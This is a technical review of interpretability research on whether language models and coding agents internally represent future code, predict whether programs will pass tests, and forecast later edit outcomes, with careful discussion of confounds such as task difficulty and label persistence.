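General models can also represent code they have not yet written. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on short Python problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable parts called features. They counted a feature as planning if it promoted a token that appears later in the program and if suppressing the feature early changed the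 next token, changed at least one token in between, and made the later token disappear.

One problem was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Just before the model wrote the opening bracket of this formula, a feature was already promoting the "2" in (n+2). When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model wrote a recursive formula with no "2" instead, and the program failed its tests. Of 60 problems that the model could solve, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and the rest were unclear.

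In these cases, the model planned a piece of code. It could plan to write the "2" without representing 35, the value the function returns for n = 5. Even the evidence for planning is open to question in this example, because the feature traces back to the first layer at the word "find" in the prompt. The model had done very little computation by that point, so suppressing the feature may have disrupted its processing of the problem rather than a plan.

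*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found similar look-ahead in a general model that chooses actions instead of writing code. In this 2026 study, after GPT-OSS-20B had reasoned in writing, a probe identified its next action 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The written reasoning may already have pointed to that action. In models that write code, Di Cicco and Silva and colleagues looked for coarser predictions, such as whether tests will pass.

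Being able to decode a future token does not by itself show that a model is planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many later numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce them. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a later token causes it to write that token and also shapes the words leading up to it. Jin and Rinard did not intervene on their model's hidden states, so their look-ahead scores can't show either effect.

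One of Hanna and Ameisen's tasks requires a model to compute a value before writing it. The model has to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and it can choose correctly between "is" and "are" only if it has already computed that one dog remains. They found that Qwen-3 models planned in this way, but only the largest they studied closely, with 14 billion parameters, consistently succeeded on such simple tasks. Smaller ones could do the subtraction but still wrote "are" before the 1. Even the large models seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets, which need longer plans.

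Working out the number of dogs early helps a model write grammatical English, but working out a program's output early often doesn't help it write the code, because a line that prints a sum is the same whatever the sum is.

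## Do activations show whether code will pass its tests before the tests run?

Probes can often predict whether a model's code will pass its tests, sometimes before the model has written any of it. Much of this signal seems to reflect how hard the problem is for the model. Probes are much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same problem will pass. Researchers who tried to use the signal to improve a model's code had little success.

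### Before the model writes any code

Di Cicco's probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and predicted test results with an AUC of 0.881, or 0.842 after correcting for prompt length. The experiment used 444 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, passed the tests for 40.1% of them on its first attempt.

For each number in the hidden state, the correction fits a straight line to the training problems:

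`predicted value = a + b × (number of tokens in the prompt)`

It then subtracts the prediction and trains the probe on what remains. If the line predicts 1.7 for a 400-token prompt and the actual number is 2.0, the probe receives 0.3. A straight line would miss any nonlinear effect of length, but that probably matters little here. Three nonlinear models that used only prompt length did no better than a linear one, which had an AUC of 0.657.

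Di Cicco made no similar correction for difficulty, which could matter far more. The problems included easy, medium and hard ones. Suppose there were equal numbers of each, and the model solved 80% of the easy ones, 35% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones. These invented rates average 40%, about the model's real pass rate, and the difficulty labels alone would predict the results with an AUC of 0.85. Di Cicco also cut off each answer after 1,024 tokens, so the probe might have detected which problems need long answers.

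The experiment could not show whether activations also reveal when a repair will work, because the model fixed only 20 of the 266 failed programs, even with the error messages and four more attempts. Studies of coding agents are better suited to this question.

### Is the probe reading the problem's difficulty?

The words of a problem are a much stronger baseline than its length. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted whether at least one of five attempts at a LiveCodeBench problem would pass. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a probe at the end of the prompt had an AUC of 0.91. A classifier that used only the problem's words, with rarer ones weighted more heavily, reached 0.86, and a word count reached 0.64. Most of what the probe could predict was thus predictable from the problem's vocabulary, perhaps because certain words indicate a hard topic.

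Difficulty for a model differs from difficulty for people, however. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used about 4,000 competition maths problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted these ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, and the model's own success rate with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. The probes trained on a model's results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. At least in maths, then, the activations contain information about which problems are hard for that particular model.

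This information was harder to read when a model reasoned longer. On maths problems, the AUC for gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high setting, while its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. On LiveCodeBench, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.71 at all three settings. A model that reasons at length can presumably correct early mistakes, so less of the outcome is determined when it finishes reading the problem. Results from small models that answer immediately may therefore overstate how well a probe could predict the success of the strongest current models.

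Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether such a signal carries over to new kinds of question, but did not use code. They had six models answer trivia questions, then subtracted the average hidden state for questions a model got wrong from the average for those it got right. This direction predicted success on other trivia questions with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83. A classifier given only a separate model's numerical summary of the question's text did better for five of the six models.

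The direction did better than the text classifier on questions about which country a city is in, reversing the earlier result. Without retraining, the direction scored 0.73 to 0.88 and the text classifier 0.66 to 0.71. Apparently, the text classifier had learned which trivia questions are hard, while the activations also contained more general information about whether the model knew the answer.

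The same direction scored only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. It scored 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, so arithmetic itself does not explain the low GSM8K scores. By the end of a question, a model may already have retrieved a fact or failed to, but it has not yet worked through a solution with many steps. Programming is more like solving a multi-step problem than recalling a fact, so a general signal that the model knows the answer probably does not explain the results on code.

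### Comparing right and wrong programs

Once a program exists, researchers can compare it with another program for the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, did this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one example, the task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. These are simplified versions of a wrong program and a right one:

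```python
sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 1 and x % 2 == 1)   # wrong
sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1)   # right
```

Python counts positions from 0, so for the list [3, 5, 7] the right program returns 10 and the wrong one returns 5. CodeLlama gave the original wrong program a higher probability than the right one.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues extracted a "correctness direction" in four steps:

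1. Show the model the task with the right program and save the hidden state at the last token. Do the same with the wrong program.
2. Subtract one hidden state from the other, and repeat for other tasks.
3. Subtract the average from these differences, then find the direction along which they vary most. This is principal component analysis, or PCA. Choose the sign so that right programs tend to score higher.
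4. Score a new program by multiplying its hidden state by the direction, number by number, and adding up the results.

The first test used the direction to pick the one correct program out of four. Directions derived from the same benchmark succeeded 41% to 61% of the time on HumanEval and 50% to 56% on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. Random choice would succeed about 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, choosing the program to which the model assigned the highest probability succeeded only 5% to 6% of the time.

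That last result suggests a possible flaw in the test. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while other language models had written the three wrong ones. The models evidently assigned much lower probability to the reference solutions than to code written by language models. A direction could therefore score well by tracking the reference solutions' style, without carrying any information about whether the code works.

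The second test avoided this problem because each model ranked ten of its own programs. The table shows how often the top-ranked program passed on BigCodeBench:

| Model | Random choice | Direction from BigCodeBench pairs | Direction from synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| CodeLlama | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| OpenCoder | 7.6% | 6.8% | 8.4% |

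The direction from the benchmark's own pairs did worse than a random choice for all four models. The direction from the synthetic pairs, in which one language model wrote both the right and the wrong program, did better than random for three. This is what one would expect if the direction from the benchmark's pairs reflected who wrote a program, though the differences are only a few problems out of 367. On HumanEval, the direction from the benchmark's pairs beat a random choice by 20.6 points for Qwen2.5-Coder and 3.3 for Mistral, matched it for CodeLlama, and did 13.3 points worse for OpenCoder.

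The paper reports an average gain of 51% over a single attempt on BigCodeBench, but selecting programs at random gained 32.5%. The comparison apparently counts a problem as solved if any of several top-ranked programs passes, which means much of the gain comes from having more tries.

A later paper, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), tested 576 combinations of methods, prompts, data and models. Subtracting the average hidden state for wrong programs from the average for right ones generally worked better than PCA. This may be partly because step 3 above removes what the differences have in common if they all point from wrong to right. No setting was consistently best for the other choices. For example, averaging hidden states over the whole program gave 71% to 77% in the one-of-four test on BigCodeBench, compared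 with 48% to 54% for the last token, but the last token was better on HumanEval.

Ribeiro and colleagues also made pairs by changing one detail in a correct solution, such as a plus sign to a minus sign, and keeping the altered program if it failed the tests. A direction trained on these BigCodeBench pairs identified the correct program 83.3% of the time on new pairs of the same kind. In the benchmark's original one-of-four test, it succeeded only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for directions trained on the original pairs. On HumanEval the gap was much smaller, 47.6% against 52.8%.

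Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different skill from judging independent attempts. Authorship could also have contributed, because a solution and its damaged copy share a style. But the BigCodeBench score stayed at 19.0% when the researchers added faulty programs rewritten by a language model, which is some evidence against this.

### How pooling hides differences in difficulty

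*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) measured how much of the correctness signal comes from the problem and how much from the program. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each wrote ten programs per problem. Each model then read its own programs and judged whether each was correct, answering Yes or No without reasoning first.

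The researchers compared six ways of predicting the test results without running the code:

- the probability the model gives to "Yes", which they call confidence
- a linear probe on the hidden state just before the model answers
- the PCA direction that Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used
- the similarity of the model's hidden states across its attempts at a problem
- two methods based on a small part of the hidden state that controls the Yes or No answer

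Campos and colleagues trained the predictors on one programming language and tested them on another, using LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. No problem appeared in both training and testing. The table gives the AUC for predicting whether a program passes. It omits the similarity measure, which scores whole problems instead of individual programs.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
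|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Linear probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| PCA direction | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Swapping the controlling part | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| Probe on the controlling part | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

In the language the researchers trained on, the hidden states were clearly more informative than confidence. In a new language, an advantage of about 0.05 remained for Qwen3-Coder, but there was no significant advantage for gpt-oss.

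These figures pool programs from all problems, so a predictor can score well by identifying the problems a model tends to solve. Take an easy problem for which four of five programs pass, and a hard one for which one of five passes. A predictor gives every program for the easy problem a score of 0.8 and every program for the hard one 0.2. There are 25 ways to pair a passing program with a failing one:

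| Passing program from | Failing program from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy problem | hard problem | 16 | 16 |
| easy problem | easy problem | 4 | 2 (ties) |
| hard problem | hard problem | 4 | 2 (ties) |
| hard problem | easy problem | 1 | 0 |

A tie counts as half a point, so the pooled AUC is 20/25, or 0.80. But the predictor gives the same score to every program for the same problem, so it can't help anyone choose between them. If we compare only programs for the same problem, its AUC is 0.5.

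The real predictors were a little less extreme. In a new language, their pooled AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, and their AUC within problems from 0.58 to 0.64. For Qwen3-Coder, simple confidence was best at comparing programs for the same problem, with an AUC of 0.629. The trained predictors for gpt-oss did better in the language they were trained on, with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.78.

Campos and colleagues also trained predictors on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench. These scored 0.58 to 0.66, close to predictors trained on BigCodeBench itself. The ability to recognise problems that a model finds hard evidently carries over between benchmarks, though no method predicted BigCodeBench results well. Similarity between a model's attempts did not reliably predict even which problems it would mostly solve. For Qwen3-Coder on the three languages, this method had an AUC of 0.528, while every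 other method reached at least 0.77.

### Reading during writing or asking afterwards

A signal that appears after someone asks "is this correct?" might not have existed while the model was writing. Campos and colleagues checked this by training the same kind of probe on hidden states from the original generation. These are the AUCs for programs in the training language:

| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within problem | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within problem |
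|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| Last token of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| Just before answering Yes or No | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

The probe did at least as well at the end of the code as after the question, so the information was present without anyone asking whether the code was correct. But the program is already complete at that point, so the result doesn't show how early in the writing the information appears.

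For Qwen3-Coder, the probe did almost as well before the model had written any code, with a pooled AUC of 0.891 at the last token of the prompt. All attempts at a problem start from the same prompt, so a probe at that position can't distinguish between them, and its within-problem AUC should be about 0.5. Di Cicco's 0.881 came from the same position in a smaller Qwen model on the same benchmark, and it could also come entirely from differences between problems.

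The gpt-oss results show a larger contribution from the program itself. Between the end of the prompt and the end of the code, the pooled AUC rose from 0.720 to 0.864, and the AUC within problems rose to 0.781. But the AUC within problems was only 0.623 when the programming language changed, so some of what the probe had learned was probably specific to how failing programs look in one language.

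### Controlling the model's verdict

The models were mediocre at judging whether their own code would pass its tests. Their Yes or No answers were right 57% to 74% of the time, with passing and failing programs weighted equally. Reasoning raised gpt-oss's accuracy only moderately, from 62.4% to 67.8% on a sample of 498 programs, and used about 1,100 tokens per program.

To find what determines the verdict, Campos and colleagues used distributed alignment search. Like activation patching, it copies information from one run into another, but it copies only a few directions of the hidden state and learns which ones to copy. The formula is:

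`new state = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)`

Here h_base comes from the run being changed and h_source from a run on another program. The columns of R are six perpendicular directions that define a subspace. With only one direction, R = (1, 0), a base state of (3, 4) and a source state of (−2, 7) would give (−2, 4). The first number comes from the source, and the rest of the base state stays the same.

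Training adjusts R until the swap makes the model give the source program's verdict in the base program's run. Campos and colleagues trained R using only programs that the model had judged correctly. At layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss, the swap produced the intended verdict in 91% to 95% of cases. However, a probe using the same six directions did no better than one using six random directions at predicting whether the model's verdict on a program in a new language was right, with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.58.

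These results are compatible because a subspace can control a verdict whether or not the verdict is correct. For example, if the model wrongly outputs "Yes" for a program with a bug, the six directions encode that "Yes", and copying them into another run makes the model output "Yes" there too.

The subspace was more useful in Qwen3-Coder. In a new language, a probe on it predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.668 for a probe on the whole hidden state and 0.643 for confidence. Random subspaces of the same size scored 0.48 to 0.61, so the advantage came from the learned directions, not from using fewer dimensions. The other method copies a program's activations in the subspace into runs on 16 other programs and measures how consistently this gives them the first program's verdict. It also scored 0.728, so the extra runs did not improve on the probe.

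Most of this advantage again came from identifying problems on which the model was an unreliable judge. The advantage disappeared when Campos and colleagues trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, where every trained method for Qwen3-Coder scored below 0.5. The subspace was not significantly better than the best ordinary method at predicting whether the program itself was correct.

A probe trained on whether answers are correct may also end up tracking the model's own judgement of them. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this with maths problems and questions about film actors. Lu trained probe directions on one subject, using only the answers' correctness as labels, and tested them on the other. In all eight comparisons, across four models, the directions tended to rank wrong answers that the model had confidently endorsed above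 right answers that it had confidently rejected.

Lu did not test code, and the conflicting cases are a selected subset of answers. But if Lu's result also holds for code, a probe that predicts whether code will pass its tests would be least reliable when a model is confident in a buggy program.

### Can the signal improve the code?

Steering, or adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes, tests whether a correctness signal affects the code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B on short Python problems. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state at the end of the prompt into features, and looked for features that differed between problems the model would get right and wrong.

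The best feature for predicting errors flagged 98.5% of the wrong programs, and 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong. Tahimic and Cheng consider the resulting F1 score of 0.821 reliable, but the AUC was only about 0.6. If about 70% of the programs were wrong, labelling every program as wrong would also give an F1 score of 0.82. The F1 score rose to 0.986 when the model chose its tokens more randomly, perhaps only because more of its programs then failed.

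Steering with another feature, which was active more often before correct programs, fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones. Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the first feature predicts an error. At those rates, steering would fix more programs than it broke only if at least 78% of the steered programs would otherwise fail. The first feature's 70.3% is below that threshold.

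They also changed the model's weights so it could no longer write the second feature's direction into the residual stream. This broke 83.6% of previously correct programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. But the model often wrote only comments or nothing, so the direction may be necessary for producing code in general. Steering with the direction also increased the model's attention to the test cases in the prompt by 14.6 percentage points. Those tests include the expected outputs, so the feature may have more to do with reading what the user wants than with predicting what the code will do.

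An ordinary language model can't change a token it has already written, which limits how much a late warning could help. Diffusion language models start with masked positions and fill them in over several passes, so a signal about an error could appear while parts of the program are still unwritten. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied six such models. It compared attempts at the same problem, so difficulty alone could not produce a high score.

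The probes' highest AUCs ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across the six models. Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same scores they reported, which probably makes these figures somewhat too high. In one model, DiffuCoder-7B, the probes could also distinguish programs that differed by a small edit, such as `<` in place of `<=`, a result that differences in style can't easily explain. The AUCs for these programs were 0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks.

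The model's own confidence was about as informative as the probe. For DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and the better of two confidence measures scored 0.838, on only 19 problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary autoregressive model, the probe scored 0.677 and confidence scored 0.703.

Miglani and colleagues then added the probe's direction to DiffuCoder's activations as it generated code for 30 tasks:

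| Change to the activations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Towards "pass" | 14 |
| Towards "pass", at masked positions only | 15 |
| A random direction | 15 |
| Towards "fail" | 5 |

In a separate experiment, DiffuCoder solved 43.3% of tasks without steering, 38.8% when steered towards "pass", and 29.8% when steered towards "fail". Steering it equally strongly in random directions gave an average of 42.9%. The probe's direction therefore affects the code, but in these tests steering along it only made the code worse.

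Miglani and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that later computation partly cancels the change. The second is that programs fail for many different reasons, such as stopping a loop too early, not updating a variable, or using the wrong algorithm. A direction averaged over all these failures may encode that something is wrong without encoding whether a particular `<` should be `<=`.

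## How far ahead do a coding agent's activations predict the results of its edits?

A coding agent works on the same software for dozens of steps, so its activations could in principle anticipate edits it won't make until much later. Silva and colleagues found that probes could predict slightly better than chance whether the code would pass its tests about 25 steps later. But test results often stay the same for many steps, and some tasks are much harder than others. Either could explain this finding without any foresight. Researchers who used some of the same runs to compare attempts at the same task found almost no sign early in a run of how it would end.

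### The runs and their labels

Silva and colleagues gave two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 1,231 tasks from real software projects, taken from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that covers several programming languages. At each step, the agent reasons and then issues a command, for example to read a file, edit code or run tests. The models produced 22,714 runs, each limited to 100 steps, with a median length of 52.

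Most steps leave the code unchanged, and the median run contains two edits. After each edit, the researchers labelled the code for the four properties in the table below, and each label applies until the next edit. If an edit at step 20 leaves a test failing and the next edit comes at step 35, all 15 steps from 20 to 34 carry the label "fails".

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each property, model, benchmark and layer. They kept all attempts at the same task together in either the training set or the test set, so a probe could not rely on memorizing how a task usually turned out.

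### Reading the state of the current code

The table shows the AUC at the best of the five layers tested:

| Property of the current code | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 0.571 | 0.587 | 0.779 | 0.737 |
| Passes all tests | 0.727 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.832 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.708 | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.841 |
| Breaks a passing test | 0.678 | 0.721 | 0.745 | 0.792 |

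The middle layers were usually the most informative. For Qwen on Verified, the AUC for passing all tests was 0.648 at layer 1, 0.828 at layer 31 and 0.751 at layer 40, the last layer.

Probes that predict whether code will pass all tests also worked on a benchmark they weren't trained on. Qwen's probes scored 0.767 when trained on Verified and tested on Pro, and 0.781 in the other direction. Laguna's scored 0.645 and 0.669. Probes that predict whether code will parse fell to near chance on the other benchmark, probably because nearly all the code on Verified parsed.

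The transfer results show that most of the probes were detecting more than the quirks of one benchmark. But a probe that detects hard tasks, or the late stages of a run, could transfer just as well as one that predicts the results of edits.

The probes may also have detected results that the agent had already seen. A label covers every step until the next edit, including steps after the agent has run tests and read their output. Agents often run tests. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 147,002 recorded runs by other models. In its main set, 87.5% of the runs still going after 20,000 tokens had already included a test command, though only 32.8% had included an edit. The scores for current code therefore mix prediction with memory of earlier output.

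### Looking up to 50 steps ahead

To look ahead, Silva and colleagues kept the hidden states but changed the labels:

`hidden state at step s → does the code pass at step s + k?`

The paper trains probes for k from 0 to 50. For Laguna at the best layer, the AUC for predicting whether all tests pass was about 0.77 on Verified and 0.82 on Pro at k = 0. These scores fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps, then levelled off near 0.52 and 0.60 at 50 steps. The k = 0 scores differ from those in the table above because they come from a different test set. The appendix shows curves of the same shape for Qwen on both benchmarks.

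Silva and colleagues define the agent's "latent programming horizon" as the range over which the probes beat chance. The signal is weak at the far end of this range.

The main test used only states with at least 50 steps still to go, which left out 40% to 60% of the runs. Because runs were limited to 100 steps, every state came from the first half of its run, and a 60-step run contributed only about its first ten steps. AUC also fell with distance in a shorter test, which looked at most 15 steps ahead and kept 90% to 99% of the runs.

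### Labels that stay the same

With so few edits per run, the code 25 steps later is often the code the agent has now. In that case, a probe can predict the later result just by detecting the current one. Consider an invented run of 12 steps, with edits at steps 3 and 8, and a probe that looks two steps ahead:

| Step | What the agent does | Passes now? | Passes two steps later? |
|---|---|---|---|
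| 3 | makes the first edit | no | no |
| 4 | runs the tests | no | no |
| 5 | reads a file | no | no |
| 6 | reads another file | no | yes |
| 7 | searches the code | no | yes |
| 8 | makes the second edit | yes | yes |
| 9 | runs the tests | yes | yes |
| 10 | reviews the changes | yes | yes |

Copying the current label gives the right answer at all of the eight steps except 6 and 7, the only two that require foresight. Copying has an AUC of 0.80 because it ranks 9 of the 15 pairs correctly and ties on the other 6.

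It is possible to work out how much persistence would be enough to explain Laguna's results. Suppose a probe detects only whether the code passes now. Let a be how often the code already passes at steps where it will also pass k steps later, and let b be how often it passes at steps where it will fail k steps later. Then:

`look-ahead AUC = 0.5 + (current AUC − 0.5) × (a − b)`

In the example, a is 3/5 and b is 0. Copying knows the current label perfectly, so its current AUC is 1 and the formula gives 0.80 again. The next table applies the formula to Laguna's approximate scores:

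| Steps ahead | AUC on Verified | a − b needed | AUC on Pro | a − b needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

On Verified, persistence alone would explain the score at 25 steps if the code already passed at 40% of the steps where it would later pass and at 21% of those where it would later fail. That seems plausible for runs with so few edits. On Pro, the gap between these two percentages would have to be larger, so persistence may explain only part of those scores.

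Silva and colleagues' shuffled-label control can't rule out this explanation, because shuffling breaks the hidden states' link to the current result as well as to later ones.

Comparing the probe with a baseline that predicts the later label from the current one would better show how much the hidden state adds. The grid robot study made this comparison with its no-change baseline, which did about as well as the best look-ahead probe.

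Scoring only the steps whose label changes would make copying fail every time, but a probe trained on those steps alone could detect the current result and reverse it. It would be safer to compare steps with the same current label. Among steps where the code fails now, a probe that predicts later results should give higher scores to those where the code will pass later. In the example, it should rank steps 6 and 7 above steps 3, 4 and 5. Copying gives all five the same score, for an AUC of 0.5. Step number is still a clue because the steps just before a successful edit come later in the run, so the comparison should be between steps from different runs at a similar stage.

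### Hard tasks stay hard

A task's difficulty lasts for the whole run, so a probe that detects hard tasks can predict failure any number of steps ahead. Splitting the data by task does not prevent this, because a hard task in the test set can resemble hard tasks in the training set.

Repeated attempts at a task often end the same way. Each of Silva and colleagues' models attempted each of the 500 Verified tasks ten times. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Laguna's ten attempts included both successes and failures on only 40.6% of those tasks, and Qwen's on 34.8%. The paper also cites a predictor that uses only properties of the task and reaches an AUC of 0.841 on new Verified tasks, or 0.786 from the problem description alone. Those scores are for predicting a run's final result,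 so they aren't directly comparable with Silva and colleagues' figures, but they are in the same range.

Difficulty can predict results even better when measured directly. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) measured a task's difficulty as the share of 16 other models that failed it. This share predicted failure in 2,840 runs by seven models with an AUC of 0.924, without using any data from the runs themselves. Classifiers given the text of a run's first 20 steps reached only 0.62 to 0.63. Adding their scores did not measurably improve a prediction based on difficulty and the model's identity.

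However, difficulty can't explain all of Silva and colleagues' curve. A task's difficulty doesn't change during a run, so a probe that detected only difficulty should not lose most of its accuracy as it predicts further ahead. The steep drop suggests that the probes also detect something about the current state, such as a recent test result or whether the agent has edited the code yet. The flat part at the end is closer to what difficulty would produce, particularly on Pro, where the AUC was still about 0.60 at 50 steps.

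### Comparing attempts at the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues removed differences in difficulty by comparing successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. They write the ordinary, pooled AUC as a weighted average:

`pooled AUC = w × AUC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUC between tasks`

Here w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs attempt the same task. For Laguna's runs, w is 0.00068, so the pooled AUC depends almost entirely on comparisons between runs of different tasks.

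They used Silva and colleagues' recorded runs on Verified to ask a slightly different question, whether linear probes could predict a run's eventual success. They fed the recorded text back through each model and trained the probes on its hidden state at the end of the 1st, 3rd, 5th and 10th turns. Within tasks, the average AUC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one combination of layer and turn, for Qwen, was significantly better than chance after correction for the number of tests, with an AUC of 0.551.

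A feature that contained the outcome scored 1.000, so the method could find a signal when there was one. The hidden states also held other information, such as which software project the task came from and how long the run had been going. For Laguna, a baseline using only three measures of length had a pooled AUC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's at every turn tested. Within tasks, that baseline scored about 0.50.

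These results make it unlikely that a linear probe could find a strong early forecast of a run's final result in the activations, but they don't rule out a weak one. For Laguna, the test would probably have detected an AUC of 0.554 or more, but could have missed one of 0.53. It also excluded Laguna's runs above 16,000 tokens, while the median run in Silva and colleagues' data had 36,000.

Whether probes can predict a run's final result doesn't determine what they can predict about the next edit. Once an agent has found the bug and decided how to fix it, its activations might represent the fix's success a few steps before it happens, even if nothing in its first ten turns distinguished that run from a failed one. Testing this would require using Silva and colleagues' step-by-step labels to compare steps from the same task that have the same current label.

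### Signs of failure later in a run

Studies that use only the text of a run also find little difference early on between attempts that succeed and attempts that fail. Srinivasan and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task. At 20,000 tokens into a run, its AUC for distinguishing attempts at the same task was 0.50, which is chance level. A simpler model based on counts of actions, such as edits and test runs, scored 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of runs were still going.

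Mistakes often happen well before these signs appear. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and found that the decisive error came at a median of step 7, while the median run lasted 27 steps. Early prediction may fail partly because the agent doesn't detect its error. If it has misdiagnosed the bug, its activations may represent a successful repair of the wrong thing.

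Failures may also be harder to predict in stronger models. Across 17 models working on coding and other tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the within-task AUC for predicting failure tended to be lower for more capable models. It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These predictions were based on the agents' behaviour, so they don't show whether the strongest models' activations contain more information about failures than their behaviour does.

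In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that addresses several of these problems. They ran the tests after each edit and carried the result forward, much as Silva and colleagues did, but also trained the monitor on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task, matched by how far through the run they were. The monitor raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. With thresholds set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 20.4% of the tokens used by one Qwen agent, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps. The text of a run evidently contained useful information beyond its length.

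Restarting from scratch after an alarm hardly helped. With a looser threshold, this raised the share of tasks solved from 66.6% to 66.8%. Many of the alarms may have occurred on tasks that the agent would fail again. Letting the new attempt reuse the stopped run's edits raised the share to 71.8%.

### Probes of other agents

Some studies of agents that don't write code have reported much stronger early signals. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied three small models playing a crafting game and shopping on a simulated website. In several cases, linear probes predicted failure from the first round of interaction, when predictions based on the agents' behaviour were barely better than chance. In the best case, stopping the runs that the probes flagged saved 60.2% of the generated tokens when the target was to keep 90% of the successful runs.

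Ruan and colleagues tested their probes on new tasks, but their behavioural baseline didn't include the task's description, and they didn't compare attempts at the same task. Their probes could therefore have been detecting which tasks were hard. Bulut (2026) found this effect with maths problems in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, after reconstructing an earlier probe that appeared to predict success from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. The probe's AUC was 0.849 when all problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem.

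*Goal-Drift Probes* reports an even higher figure, an AUC of 0.989 for predicting failure three steps ahead in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. To test whether the probe was only tracking how long the agent had been playing, the paper removed everything in the activations that varied linearly with the step number, and the AUC was still at least 0.939. A similar correction would be useful for coding agents. Information about the task could also help a probe, since the task could be identified from the same activations with 83.4% accuracy.

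### Does the agent use the information?

Silva and colleagues note that their probes show only that the information can be decoded, not that it affects what the agent does. They leave testing for an effect, by steering along a probe's direction, to future work. They studied only two open models, one agent program and two benchmarks. They expect similar results in frontier models but have not tested any.

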